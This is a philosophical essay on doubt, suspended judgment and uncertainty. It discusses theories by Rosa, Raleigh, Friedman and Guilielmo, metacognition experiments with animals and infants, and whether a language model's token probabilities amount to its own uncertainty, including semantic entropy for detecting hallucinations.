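Rosa describes a case in which someone seems to be uncertain without having a credence in any answer. Maria, a young student, knows that there are eight planets in the solar system but not what they are. Her teacher asks, "What is the largest planet in the solar system?" Maria understands every word and knows that an answer would have the form "*x* is the largest planet in the solar system." But she has no concept of Mercury or Venus, so she can't consider the claim that either is the largest, let alone find it 20 percent likely.

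Rosa concludes that Maria's uncertainty does not consist in attitudes toward the possible answers. (Maria presumably does have a concept of the Earth, even if nobody has told her that it is a planet. The example would work better with the moons of Jupiter, since a child may know that there are several without having heard of any of them.)

A defender of credences could look for a vaguer claim, such as that something Maria cannot name is the largest planet. Maria is practically certain of this, but she can lose that certainty and still be uncertain which planet is largest. This happens if the teacher writes the eight names on the board, because Maria can then name every planet but still has no idea which one is the largest. Her certainty that one of the eight is the largest has the opposite problem, since it will remain after she learns that the answer is Jupiter.

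Descriptions work better than names for identifying the possible answers. If Maria knows that the planets are at different distances from the Sun, she can think of them as the closest, the second closest, and so on, and have a credence of 1/8 that each is the largest. These credences would change in the right way as she learned more. So she could have credences in answers to the question without knowing any planet's name.

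However, Maria seems uncertain as soon as she understands the question and finds that she has no answer, whether or not she has thought of ranking the planets by distance. The method also requires a list of possible answers to divide credence among. Someone who wonders what the Earth's core is made of can reserve some credence for "a substance I have never heard of", but someone who wonders why grass is green may have no idea what the possible answers are.

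Perhaps, then, Maria's uncertainty is a belief that she does not know what the largest planet is. This belief would disappear, as it should, when the teacher tells her the answer. Rosa objects that small children and animals can have questioning attitudes without thinking about their own knowledge, a point he takes from Peter Carruthers. Whether they can is a separate dispute, and Maria is surely old enough to have the belief. But this belief includes a question in its content, so a theory that relied on it would still have to explain how Maria can think about a question when she can't think about its answers.

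Even if Rosa is right that Maria is uncertain, it is less clear that Maria doubts anything. It sounds a little odd to say that she is in doubt about what the largest planet is. We would more naturally speak of doubt if a classmate told her it was Mercury and she wasn't sure whether to believe him. But then she could consider his claim and have a credence in it. So the case is stronger evidence that uncertainty can exist without credences than that doubt can.

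### Raleigh's belief-based account

Raleigh thinks that suspended judgment does involve a belief about oneself. On his account, a person suspends judgment about whether *p* when all of the following hold:

- She believes that she cannot yet tell, from her evidence, whether *p*.
- She neither believes nor disbelieves that *p*.
- Her belief that she cannot tell is her reason for staying neutral.

A juror who has read half the files in a case can meet these conditions. She has to think that she can't tell yet, but she doesn't need a theory of evidence or the belief that the files are inconclusive. She might expect the other half to settle the case, or think that nothing ever will. The last condition excludes people who are neutral for the wrong sort of reason. If the thought that she can't tell gives the juror such a bad headache that she forgets about the case, the thought has caused her neutrality,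 but she is not suspending judgment.

Raleigh's main argument is that evidence can make suspended judgment rational or irrational. A juror who has seen conclusive proof of guilt should not suspend judgment, while one whose evidence is evenly balanced should. Evidence has this effect on beliefs because a belief represents the world as being a certain way, and evidence indicates whether the world is that way. It does not have the same effect on hoping or imagining. A man watching the rain can hope or imagine that it is sunny, and his evidence gives him no reason to stop. Raleigh argues that if suspended judgment involved no belief or credence, it would be a mystery why evidence should bear on it. If it involves the belief that one can't tell, evidence bears on it for the same reason it bears on any other belief.

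The account also explains why a person should sometimes suspend judgment even when her evidence is good. If the juror has not slept for two days, she may have reason to think she can't tell what the evidence shows, even though it proves the defendant's guilt.

But some of Friedman's examples count against Raleigh's contrast between belief and other attitudes. Wondering whether Bob went to the party does not seem to be a belief, yet it conflicts with knowing that he went. Raleigh answers that wondering conflicts with knowing only if it includes a belief that one does not know the answer. Without that belief, he sees nothing wrong with inquiring into something one already knows. A mathematician may look for a fifth proof of a theorem because she enjoys it, or a lawyer who knows his client is innocent may collect more evidence to persuade a jury. Friedman regards such activity as an imitation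 of inquiry. It does seem more natural to say that the lawyer wonders how to convince the jury than that he wonders whether his client is innocent. This suggests that his question has changed, so he is not a clear example of someone who inquires into what he knows.

On Raleigh's account, suspended judgment is quite a sophisticated attitude. He accepts this, and says that a toddler or a dog can be hesitant or uncertain but that it would be strange to call either agnostic. He also accepts that nobody could suspend judgment about everything, as some ancient skeptics apparently hoped to, because every suspension would involve a belief.

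### Suspending judgment without wanting an answer

Raleigh also objects that people can suspend judgment about a question they are not trying to answer. Someone may suspend judgment about whether the number of hairs in his left nostril is odd or even because he doesn't care. A philosopher may suspend judgment about whether the universe appeared ten minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, and be convinced that no evidence could ever settle it. Many agnostics about God similarly think that suspending judgment is the best they will ever be able to do, and don't do it in order to find the answer later.

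Friedman could reply that an inquiring attitude requires only openness to new information. Raleigh thinks this requirement would be too weak. People are open to new information about things they already know, and they should be, since they might find evidence that they were mistaken. By that standard, they would be inquiring into almost everything they know, which Friedman says they ought not to do.

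The best reply is in Friedman's response to another critic, Matthew McGrath, where she compares suspended judgment with curiosity. A person can be curious about something all her life and never try to find out, perhaps because she knows she can't. Curiosity also requires more than openness to evidence. Someone who knows that a lecture starts at noon is no longer curious about when it starts, though she would still notice an announcement that it had moved. In the same way, an agnostic may have given up looking for evidence about God and still care whether God exists. Friedman thinks that suspending judgment requires no more than a mild interest in the question.

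McGrath thinks someone can suspend judgment without any curiosity about the question. In his example, someone has to judge whether an employee should lose their job, and better evidence will arrive next week. He is afraid he will give in to the temptation to decide too early, so he makes himself lose all curiosity about the question until then. McGrath thinks he is still suspending judgment. Friedman replies that if he really lost all interest in the question, he would be back in the null state, like someone who had never considered it. She asks why anyone would keep a question in mind without caring at all about the answer.

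This handles the agnostic well, and Raleigh finds it plausible that a person who doesn't care about his nostril hairs has no opinion about them. It works less well for someone who has studied a question thoroughly and then lost interest. Suppose a retired detective spent ten years on a murder and no longer cares who did it. If someone asks whether the husband was guilty, she can say at once that the evidence doesn't settle it. Her position seems different from that of someone who never considered the case. Friedman allows that people can track gaps in their knowledge through beliefs about what they don't know, so Friedman could say that the detective has such a belief and no longer suspends judgment.

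Here the two sides agree about the detective's state of mind and disagree mainly about what to call it. There seem to be two states, having an open question and judging that one can't tell, which often but not always occur together. In *Being neutral*, McGrath (2021) distinguishes three ways of being neutral (agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgment) and holds that only agnosticism belongs in the same category as belief.

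### Where doubt belongs

The usual list of attitudes is belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, and it doesn't list doubt separately. Doubting that something is so can be grouped with disbelief, but being in doubt is harder to classify. Suppose a woman hears strange noises at night and is left in doubt about whether ghosts haunt her house. Either she is suspending judgment or the list is incomplete.

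Guilielmo (2024), in *Doubt and suspension*, argues that a person who is in doubt about whether something is so is suspending judgment about it. He calls his position the No-Difference View because it implies that there is no substantial difference between the two states. On this view, being in doubt is the third attitude on the list under another name.

Some of his evidence is historical. A character in one of George Berkeley's dialogues says that doubting signifies "a suspense between the two sides" of a question. Scholastic philosophers distinguished negative doubt, in which a person has no good reason for either answer, from positive doubt, in which the reasons on each side are equally strong. In Guilielmo's examples, Kate has negative doubt when she looks at a photograph of a crowd and cannot tell whether the number of people is odd or even. Edmund has positive doubt when he sees a figure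 in a Paris shop window that looks as much like a man as like a dummy. In 1903 Robert Flint described doubt as suspending judgment because one judges that neither answer would be warranted, which is close to what Raleigh now says about suspension.

Guilielmo also argues that the same evidence justifies both doubt and suspended judgment. Suppose an urn contains a hundred balls, each red or white. A woman may suspend judgment about whether the next ball will be red if she has no information about the mixture, or if she knows there are fifty of each. In both cases it would be equally reasonable for her to be in doubt. He adds that it is simpler to recognize one state of mind than two.

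Guilielmo does not claim to have proved his view, and accepts that doubt and suspended judgment could obey the same rules and still be different states. His strongest point is that nobody has described a case in which evidence justifies only one of them. One possible counterexample is a man who is fairly sure that the bank will be open tomorrow but puts off judging because a mistake would be very expensive. He seems to suspend judgment with hardly any doubt. Guilielmo replies that putting off a judgment is an action, whereas suspended judgment in his sense is the state of being unable to make up one's mind.

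Doubt and suspended judgment could still differ in how they feel, since people can suspend judgment calmly and doubt is often uncomfortable. Guilielmo leaves this question for later work. Friedman thinks that doubt and suspension are different, though both push a person toward an answer, while Lee identifies suspended judgment with the middle degrees of doubt. If Guilielmo is right, the dispute between Friedman and Raleigh is also a dispute about doubt. The retired detective would then be in doubt about the husband's guilt on Raleigh's account but not on Friedman's.

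### A machine with an open question

A machine could have an open question without having probabilities. Rosa calls this categorical uncertainty, and illustrates it with a medical diagnosis program that stores facts and rules as formulas. *D*(*a*) means that patient *a* has disease *D*, and ?*D*(*a*) is the question whether the patient has it. When a doctor enters this question, the program searches its stored information for premises from which it can derive either *D*(*a*) or its denial. If it can derive neither, and it adds ?*D*(*a*) to its model of the world, Rosa says it is uncertain whether the patient has the disease.

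Suppose one of a program's rules is that a patient with a fever and a positive blood test has the disease, and another is that a patient with a negative test does not. If its data show that a patient has a fever but include no test result, the program can't derive an answer, and the question stays open. This process doesn't require any numbers. A program that treated everything it couldn't derive as false would conclude that the patient did not have the disease.

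Sometimes a program has stored a question that it can answer once it finishes searching. Rosa describes the program as explicitly uncertain, because the question is in its model, but as having an implicit answer, because it needs no new information. The program is like the woman who wonders where her keys are when the answer is already in her memory.

Storing the question is not enough, since a program might write every unanswered query to a file and never read the file. As with stored probabilities, Rosa requires the formula to have the effects that uncertainty typically has. While ?*D*(*a*) is in the model, the program should not recommend a drug that is safe only for patients without the disease. It might request a blood test, and it should return to the question when the result arrives. Once it has derived an answer, it should remove the question and stop requesting tests. An engineer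 could check whether the stored question caused this behavior by deleting it and seeing whether the program still withheld the drug and requested the test.

Such a program would have much of what Friedman requires, including something like an interest in the answer if it kept looking for one. Raleigh would also require it to represent that its information did not settle the question, and to remain neutral for that reason. It could do this by recording that its search had failed and consulting that record before making a diagnosis. Probabilities would help by letting it test first for the disease the patient most likely had. But a program could also assign *D*(*a*) a probability of 0.5 and never look for a blood test. It would then have at most a middling credence, and would not be treating the question as open.

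## Whether doubt requires awareness of one's own ignorance

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates is sure that he does not know what piety is. He questions Euthyphro, who has no better account of it but is confident that he knows, and is even prosecuting his own father in the name of piety.

Someone can also be sensitive to his ignorance without being aware of it. A man trying to recall an old phone number may answer more slowly the less well he remembers it. He has an internal signal of his ignorance that varies with the strength of his memory and affects what he does, though he may never notice it. He is aware of his ignorance only if he also represents himself as not knowing the number.

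Theories of doubt differ over how much awareness of one's own ignorance they require. None of them treats ignorance alone as enough, since Euthyphro is ignorant but has no doubts. Raleigh requires awareness for suspended judgment, because his juror has to believe that she can't tell whether the defendant is guilty. Roush's self-doubt also requires an opinion about one's own reliability. The other theories require less. A credence is usually about the world rather than the person who has it, though it can serve as a signal because it tends to fall when the evidence gets worse. Peirce and Lee require a state that responds to signs of error and makes a person hesitate or inquire. Friedman requires an open question, and Moon requires the thought that things might be otherwise, which he denies is a thought about one's own knowledge.

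If doubt requires awareness of one's own ignorance, then animals and infants that lack this awareness never doubt, however much they hesitate and check. Psychologists have studied metacognition in animals and infants by investigating whether and how well they monitor their own cognitive states and use the result to guide thought or action.

### Animals that decline a test

In the 1990s, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues began giving animals a way to decline hard questions. A dolphin had to respond differently to high and low tones, and could use a third response to skip a trial. It skipped mostly when the tone was close to the boundary. Discover's *Monkeys show they know what they know* describes a later experiment in which two rhesus monkeys saw a series of images, then a single image, and had to indicate whether it had been in the series. They could respond "there", "not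 there" or "don't know". Smith's team concluded that monkeys can evaluate whether they know an answer.

Simpler explanations of the third response don't require the dolphin to be aware of its own ignorance. The dolphin may have learned that certain tones rarely brought a reward, and avoided them. Or it may have chosen the third response by default when neither of the others attracted it strongly.

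Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used a design whose results are harder to explain in these ways. Each of two monkeys saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. On two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could decline the test for a less preferred food, but it had to decide before the test pictures appeared. On the rest, it had to take the test.

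Comparing these trials shows whether the monkey declines when it has forgotten the picture. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on half of the trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures. It will be right on 62.5 percent of the tests it has to take. It will do no better on the tests it chooses to take if it declines at random, but it will get them all right if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose, and the difference was clearest after long delays.

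The monkeys had not yet seen the test pictures, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the pictures were. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, later tested six monkeys to see whether they would still decline tests appropriately when the conditions changed. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers disrupted one monkey's memory with magnetic pulses to its brain. The monkey still declined tests appropriately, although it could see no sign that its memory was worse.

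In other experiments, the animal bets after it has answered. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on an arctic fox, describes one by Kornell, Son and Terrace. Rhesus monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, a monkey chose between an icon that gave a large reward only if the answer was right and an icon that gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after mistakes.

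### A confidence signal in rats

A signal that tracks the chance of being right can be very simple. Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues trained rats to sort odor mixtures into two categories (*Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, 2008). Mixtures were harder to sort the closer they were to the boundary between the categories. When the researchers delayed the reward, rats waited longer for it on trials where a model of the decision predicted higher confidence.

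A simplified version of such a model shows how this could work. Suppose the boundary is an even mixture of odors A and B, and on each trial the rat's nose and brain produce a slightly inaccurate reading of the percentage of A. The rat goes left if the reading is above 50 and right if it is below. Its confidence is how far the reading is from the boundary:

confidence = |reading − 50|

When the mixture is 70 percent A, most readings are close to 70, so the rat is usually right and has a confidence of about 20. It makes a mistake only if the reading falls below 50, perhaps to 48, and then its confidence is only 2. When the mixture is 52 percent A, a mistake can easily come from a reading of 40, with a confidence of 10. The model therefore predicts that rats will give up waiting soonest after mistakes on easy mixtures, and they do. In the model, the rats only compare one number with another,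 even though they look as if they have noticed their mistakes.

Kepecs and colleagues also recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Many fired at rates that closely matched the predictions of confidence models, and learned associations between odors and rewards could not readily explain this. A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, found that inactivating the region disrupted how long rats waited without making their choices less accurate. Rats therefore seem to have a confidence signal that is at least partly separate from the process that makes the choice, but neither study shows that a rat represents itself as unsure.

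### Carruthers on risk and curiosity

Carruthers thinks that animals can do well on these tests without thinking about their own minds. According to Subias and colleagues, he and Williams propose that when animals decline a test, they are responding to risk or to feelings such as anxiety.

Suppose one of Hampton's monkeys gets a reward worth 10 for a correct answer and a reward worth 4 for declining the test. It should take the test when its chance of the larger reward is above 40 percent. If it has forgotten the picture and must guess among four, its chance is 25 percent, so it should decline. To choose this way, the monkey needs an expectation about food and a preference for more of it, but it doesn't need to think that it has forgotten something.

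The monkey still needs some way to tell which trials are risky before it sees the test pictures. A critic of Carruthers can say that it must be consulting its memory. Hampton (2019) describes some monkey metacognition as apparently based on introspection of private mental states. Carruthers can accept that having or lacking a memory affects what the monkey expects, but deny that the monkey represents this memory as its own. Similarly, thirst makes an animal look for water, but the animal does not have to think about its thirst. The psychologist Josef Perner also distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

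Carruthers treats the search for information in much the same way. On his view, curiosity is one of a family of questioning attitudes that animals and infants can have without representing their own ignorance. In one test, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and an ape can bend down and look through them before choosing. Apes look more often when they did not see where the food went. If looking takes more effort, they do much less of it when they already know the answer but continue when they don't. For Carruthers, the ape's attitude would have the content "Where is the food?" and not "I don't know where the food is." Its ignorance helps cause the question without being part of what the question is about. (Rosa relies on this idea in the case of Maria and the planets.)

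An experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, which Subias and colleagues also describe, tests something closer to doubt because its subjects start with a belief. Chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes, one of which seemed to contain a larger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes around, and lenses in the windows sometimes made the other reward look larger. When the two views conflicted, chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not.

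This resembles the surprise Peirce describes, which disturbs a belief and starts an inquiry. The experiment is good evidence for doubt on Peirce's theory even if Carruthers is right and the chimpanzee was only asking which reward was larger, because a doubt about the rewards would be about that question. The experiment also shows that doubts can have different causes in different creatures. When a partner pointed to the other box, children of both ages checked again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

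### Proust on feelings of uncertainty

Proust (2019) denies that metacognition is by definition a thought about a thought. She argues that this definition turns a theoretical question into one of terminology and hampers research. Representing one's own thought as a thought requires concepts, including a concept of oneself. But someone with a word on the tip of her tongue feels that she is about to remember it, and this feeling can keep her trying whether or not she forms any judgment about her memory. Proust thinks that feelings of knowing, confidence and uncertainty can guide behavior in this way. Researchers call this procedural metacognition, and contrast it with declarative metacognition, in which a person represents her own knowledge and beliefs.

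Proust and Carruthers can therefore agree that a monkey has a feeling that responds to its ignorance, and that the monkey has no concept of memory. They can still disagree about whether to call this metacognition and about what the feeling evaluates. For Carruthers, the feeling may be anxiety about losing food, while for Proust it concerns how well the monkey is remembering or perceiving.

Some evidence favors Proust. Subias and colleagues report that Ferrigno and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a matching task with high-contrast or low-contrast images. The contrast changed how confident the monkeys were but not how often they were right. A monkey that had only learned its chance of getting food should have been equally confident about both kinds of image. The result is easier to explain if the monkeys were judging by how easy the images were to see, as people often seem to do.

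Confidence can depart from accuracy without a special feeling. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, model monkeys that judge the direction of motion and then bet on their answers. A single process of probabilistic inference explains both the judgments and the bets, and reproduces several well-known mismatches between confidence and accuracy. The modeled monkey makes the best use of its information but doesn't fully know how its evidence arises.

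Studies of the brain don't settle the matter either. Subias and colleagues review experiments in which disrupting part of the monkey prefrontal cortex impaired confidence judgments but not the decisions themselves. But Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that neurons involved in making a decision also carry information about whether it is correct. Confidence might start in the decision process and then guide bets through another region. We would then know where the signal is, but not whether it is about food or about the monkey's own performance.

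### Infants who ask for help

Human infants also act on their uncertainty before they can talk about it. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after a delay of 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds the infant pointed to a box. On other trials the experimenter hid the toy behind a curtain, so the infant could not know where it was. During training, only half of the infants learned that they could look at their parent for help, and the parent would push the correct box forward.

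When they pointed to a box, the infants who could ask for help chose the correct one 66 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent in the other group. They gave correct answers on about the same share of all trials as the other group but made fewer mistakes, as one would expect if they asked for help when they would otherwise have been wrong. If greater motivation had produced the difference, they should have given more correct answers. They also asked more often after longer delays, and more often still when they had not seen the object being hidden.

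Learned rewards are a less convincing explanation here than in animal experiments with long training, because each infant had at most two trials at each level of difficulty and requests for help did not become more common as the session went on. Goupil and colleagues also considered whether infants simply turn to a parent when no answer comes to mind. Infants in the other group sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on harder trials.

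The result has limits. Fourteen of the 40 infants who could ask for help never did, and their accuracy was 56 percent, the same as the other group's. They may have felt confident every time or not understood the option. The researchers left out another 51 infants, many because they never pointed to a box in training.

Goupil and colleagues conclude that infants monitor their uncertainty and can communicate it, which suggests that they consciously experience it. I think the experiment gives strong evidence of an internal signal and weaker evidence of awareness. An infant who looks at her mother may mean something like "Where is it?" rather than "I don't know where it is." Even if she has learned only that this look makes the right box move forward, something in her must distinguish the trials on which she is likely to be wrong, because she saves the look for those trials.

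Older children can act on their ignorance even when they don't report it accurately. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, varied what three- and four-year-olds knew about the contents of a box. The children tended to judge their ignorance accurately when deciding whether to inform another person, but they tended to overestimate their knowledge when asked directly what they knew. Perhaps they could act on a signal of ignorance before they could reliably turn it into a judgment about themselves. They may also have found the direct question hard to understand.

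### Knowing when one is right

Adults can say how confident they are, but this alone does not show that they know when they are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive bias. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her correct answers from her mistakes. Bias is her tendency to be more or less confident whether or not her answers are correct.

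Suppose Ana and Bea each answer 100 quiz questions, get 80 right, and mark 60 of their answers as "sure".

| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and sure | 57 | 48 |
| Correct and unsure | 23 | 32 |
| Wrong and sure | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong and unsure | 17 | 8 |
| Share correct when sure | 95% | 80% |
| Share correct when unsure | 58% | 80% |

Bea knows as many answers as Ana and says she is sure just as often. But she is right 80 percent of the time whether she is sure or not, so her confidence can't be used to decide which answers to trust. If she marked 90 answers as sure, her bias would change, but she might still be unable to tell her mistakes from her correct answers. Someone can also be well calibrated without any sensitivity, like the forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every morning.

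Sensitivity also depends on how good a person is at the task. Someone who guesses every answer can't tell which guesses are right, because each is right only by luck. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend comparing sensitivity with performance, which they measure by *d*′. This measure describes how well a person can tell two things apart, such as a faint tone and silence, after correcting for any tendency to favor one answer. Someone who reports a tone on 84 percent of trials with a tone and 16 percent of trials without one has a *d*′ of about 2.

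Another number, meta-*d*′, is the *d*′ that an ideal judge of her own performance would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. The ratio of the two is her metacognitive efficiency:

efficiency = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

If her meta-*d*′ is 1.4, her efficiency is 0.7, so she uses only 70 percent of the evidence available for her decisions when she rates her confidence. Researchers can use efficiency to compare people who differ in ability without mistaking a good memory for good insight into that memory.

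### Confidence as a second computation

In the simple model of the rat, one reading determines both the choice and the confidence. Such a model can't explain why people sometimes feel sure they have just made a mistake. If a person chooses the more probable of two answers and uses the same evidence to judge her choice, her confidence in it can't fall below 50 percent.

Fleming and Daw propose that people judge their own decisions by a second inference. One set of internal states drives the decision, and a related but distinct set informs the judgment about it. The person also uses the fact that she made that choice as evidence. Fleming and Daw describe the computation as equivalent to inferring how well another actor has performed:

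confidence = P(choice is correct | choice made, evidence available to the monitor)

Suppose a woman quickly presses a key to say that a shape is on the left, and her quick choices are right 75 percent of the time. That choice alone favors the left by three to one, but the evidence available a moment later favors the right by nine to one. If left and right were equally likely to begin with, and errors in the choice and the later evidence are independent, the combined odds are three to one for the right. Her confidence in her choice is then 25 percent, and she may try to correct it. In Fleming and Daw's model, the two sources can share errors, so the calculation is usually more complicated.

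This model explains how someone, perhaps Bea, can make good decisions but have poor insight into them. If the monitor uses bad evidence, or a wrong estimate of how reliable the decisions are, her confidence will be a poor guide to whether she is right, even if her choices are accurate.

This second computation may not be enough for awareness of one's own ignorance, though some philosophers may think it is. It concerns whether the person's own choice is correct, but a computation can be about a decision without representing the decision as one's own. An accounting program that estimates how often another program makes mistakes would use the same calculation if an engineer had it check its own output. Fleming and Daw's comparison with another actor suggests something similar, since a person could use the same method to judge a stranger. To be aware of her ignorance as Socrates was, she would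 also have to recognize that the unreliable actor is herself.

### Controls and their limits

The experiments suggest controls for several ways of doing well on these tests without monitoring one's own mind:

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The animal has learned to avoid stimuli that rarely bring a reward. | Use new stimuli or tasks, or withhold feedback until after several trials. |
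| It declines by default when no answer attracts it. | Offer the choice before the test, or a bet after it. |
| It relies on an outside cue, such as the length of the delay. | Compare chosen and forced tests after equal delays, or disrupt the memory directly. |
| It searches until it happens to see food. | Make searching harder, and check whether it stops only the unnecessary searches. |
| It is reacting to how much it could win or lose. | Vary the reward while keeping the information the same. |

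These controls can produce different results in different species. Capuchin monkeys readily learned to use a response for stimuli of intermediate density, but rarely used an "uncertain" response even when mistakes brought penalties. When looking for food became harder, they looked less often, whether or not they had seen where the food was. Subias and colleagues point out that capuchins are unusually willing to take risks, so a capuchin that keeps answering may be unsure but willing to gamble.

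Apes also checked the tubes more when the reward was better, even when they had seen where the food went. This counts against the explanation that they sometimes choose too eagerly to check first, since a better reward should then make them check less. It fits Carruthers's proposal that they respond to risk. As with the person defusing a bomb, checking more when the stakes are high need not be a sign of doubt.

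With good controls, behavior can show that an animal has an internal signal of its ignorance and uses it flexibly. Researchers also test whether language models have a similar signal. But an animal could pass every control in the table without representing the ignorance as its own. An animal that thinks "I have forgotten" and one that merely acts on a weak memory could decline exactly the same tests.

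A better test would look for behavior that depends on whether the problem lies in oneself or in the world. Gweon and Schulz studied 16-month-olds who could not make a toy work. The infants tended to ask for help when they were the more likely cause of the failure, and to try another toy when the toy was. This is some evidence that infants distinguish their own failures from a fault in an object. The study concerns skill rather than knowledge, though, and an infant might pass the test by learning which response fits which pattern of failure.

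Doubt does not seem to require this distinction. The chimpanzee that checked the boxes had reason to question its first choice, and it looked for evidence to settle the matter. Requiring it to think about its own ignorance too would make every doubt a doubt about oneself. But an internal signal of uncertainty is not enough for doubt if Moon is right that bees don't doubt. Goupil and colleagues cite evidence that honeybees selectively avoid difficult choices, which suggests that they have such a signal.

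## Whether a language model's probabilities are its own uncertainty

Researchers have to infer a rat's confidence from how long it waits or how its neurons fire. Language models look easier to study because they compute a probability for every possible next token, and some companies let users see the highest of these probabilities. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7. The model is 70 percent sure that Canberra is the capital only if that number is about the capital rather than the next word, and if it affects what the model does in the way that uncertainty would.

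### Uncertainty in the weights and in an output

Rosa's network for sorting product reviews learned from inconclusive data, but its output did not reflect this. Uncertain information therefore does not make a network uncertain. Rosa looks for a network's own uncertainty in its weights and in its individual outputs. Weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how strongly a network's units affect one another.

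Rosa's example of uncertainty in the weights is a network trained on too few examples to sort animals reliably into mammals and non-mammals. It classifies some bears as mammals, but for others its output means neither "mammal" nor "not a mammal". He says that this network is uncertain whether all bears are mammals. The uncertainty consists in how the network would respond to many different bears, and no single output expresses it.

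This kind of uncertainty requires an output that gives neither answer, such as 0.5 on a scale where 1 means "mammal" and 0 means "not a mammal". If the network classified even one bear as a non-mammal, Rosa would not call it uncertain, because its weights would encode the false claim that not all bears are mammals. By the same reasoning, a language model that answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "Sydney" to another, without hedging either time, is inconsistent rather than uncertain. A model that answered "Canberra" to some wordings and "I don't know" to others would be closer to Rosa's case.

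A network can also seem uncertain in a single output, as when it gives a probability of 0.2 that a picture shows a bear. Rosa thinks such an output is not uncertainty until something uses it. The network does nothing further with the number. A training algorithm may compare the number with the right answer and adjust the weights, but the algorithm does this for every output, including an output of 1, so it is not responding to uncertainty in particular.

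### A system that ignores a probability

Rosa then considers a network that gives a claim, *p*, a probability of 0.85 and passes this number to a larger system. The larger system has a rule to treat any claim with a probability above 0.8 as true, so it draws further conclusions from *p* and acts on it as if it were certain.

Rosa prefers to say that the larger system is not uncertain whether *p*, because the 0.85 does not play the role of uncertainty in it. Someone could instead say that the system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty.

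Rosa thinks that anyone who calls the system uncertain has to explain when a system inherits the uncertainty of its parts. Suppose one network in the system gives *p* a probability of 0.85, another is certain of *p*, and the system always follows the second when they disagree. It would be odd to call the whole system uncertain because of a network it overrules. Rosa also imagines a single network that predicts rain by outputting 1 whenever its input registers a probability of at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. At 0.7, this network seems to jump to a conclusion rather than to be uncertain and disregard its uncertainty. But its threshold discards the 0.7 just as the larger system's rule discards the 0.85, so it is simpler to say that neither system is uncertain. Rosa adds that people who complain that machines are not uncertain enough want them to behave differently, not just to have particular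 internal states.

He admits that his verdict raises a problem. The larger system seems defective because it fails to respect its own uncertainty, but if it has no uncertainty, nobody can criticize it for that. A critic would have to say instead that it goes beyond its evidence.

Rosa's verdict is convincing when the threshold removes every trace of the number. It is less convincing for another of his cases, in which a program stores a probability of 0.96 that Quentin will make a new movie. A separate rule makes it print "Quentin will make a new movie" because the number is above 0.95. Rosa holds that this program is not uncertain either. But if it also gives an independent claim a probability of 0.8, it will calculate a probability of about 0.77 that both are true, so the 0.96 still affects the program's other calculations as uncertainty should. People who are 96 percent sure of something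 also often assert it without a hedge.

A language model that gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and then states it without hedging could resemble either system. Suppose it writes that Australia's capital is Canberra and then plans a visit to parliament there. If it would have written the same plan at a probability of 0.99, the 0.6 makes no difference, and by Rosa's standard the model is not uncertain. Random sampling does not change this. The model will give some other answer in about four runs out of ten, perhaps also without hedging, whereas a person who is 60 percent sure would normally keep to one answer and hedge it.

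The model may still have some uncertainty of its own after it makes the flat statement. Once the program draws a token, the network continues from the text but can also use the activations it computed for earlier tokens, which may carry information about how close the choice was. If the model gave up "Canberra" more readily when a user objected than it would have given up an answer with a probability of 0.99, something in it would be functioning partly as uncertainty.

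### From words to meanings

Even if a model makes use of its probabilities, they belong to tokens, while a credence belongs to a claim. Suppose a user asks where Simone de Beauvoir was born, and the model has only three possible answers: "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It is Paris" with 0.3, and "Lyon" with 0.3. The entropy over these strings of text is:

−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.57 bits

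But "Paris" and "It is Paris" give the same answer. Together they have a probability of 0.7, so the entropy over meanings is only:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The remaining 0.69 bits come from the choice between two wordings of the same answer. Someone who looked only at the most likely string would also conclude that the model gave Paris a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.7.

Researchers call the entropy over meanings semantic entropy. They can't list everything a real model might write, so they estimate it:

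1. They put the same question to the model several times.
2. A second language model compares the answers in pairs, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. They compute the entropy of the groups from the share of answers in each.

If three of five answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the estimated entropy is 0.97 bits. A second model compares the answers and groups them, so the first model does not have to treat "Paris" and "It is Paris" as equivalent.

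Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) reports that it did better on two sets of questions than measures based on strings of tokens. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature* that used it to detect hallucinations. A post by their research group, OATML, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), warns that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error. The method is suited to errors that vary from one run to the next. In a University of Oxford announcement (2024), Farquhar acknowledged that it won't catch a model that makes the same mistake consistently.

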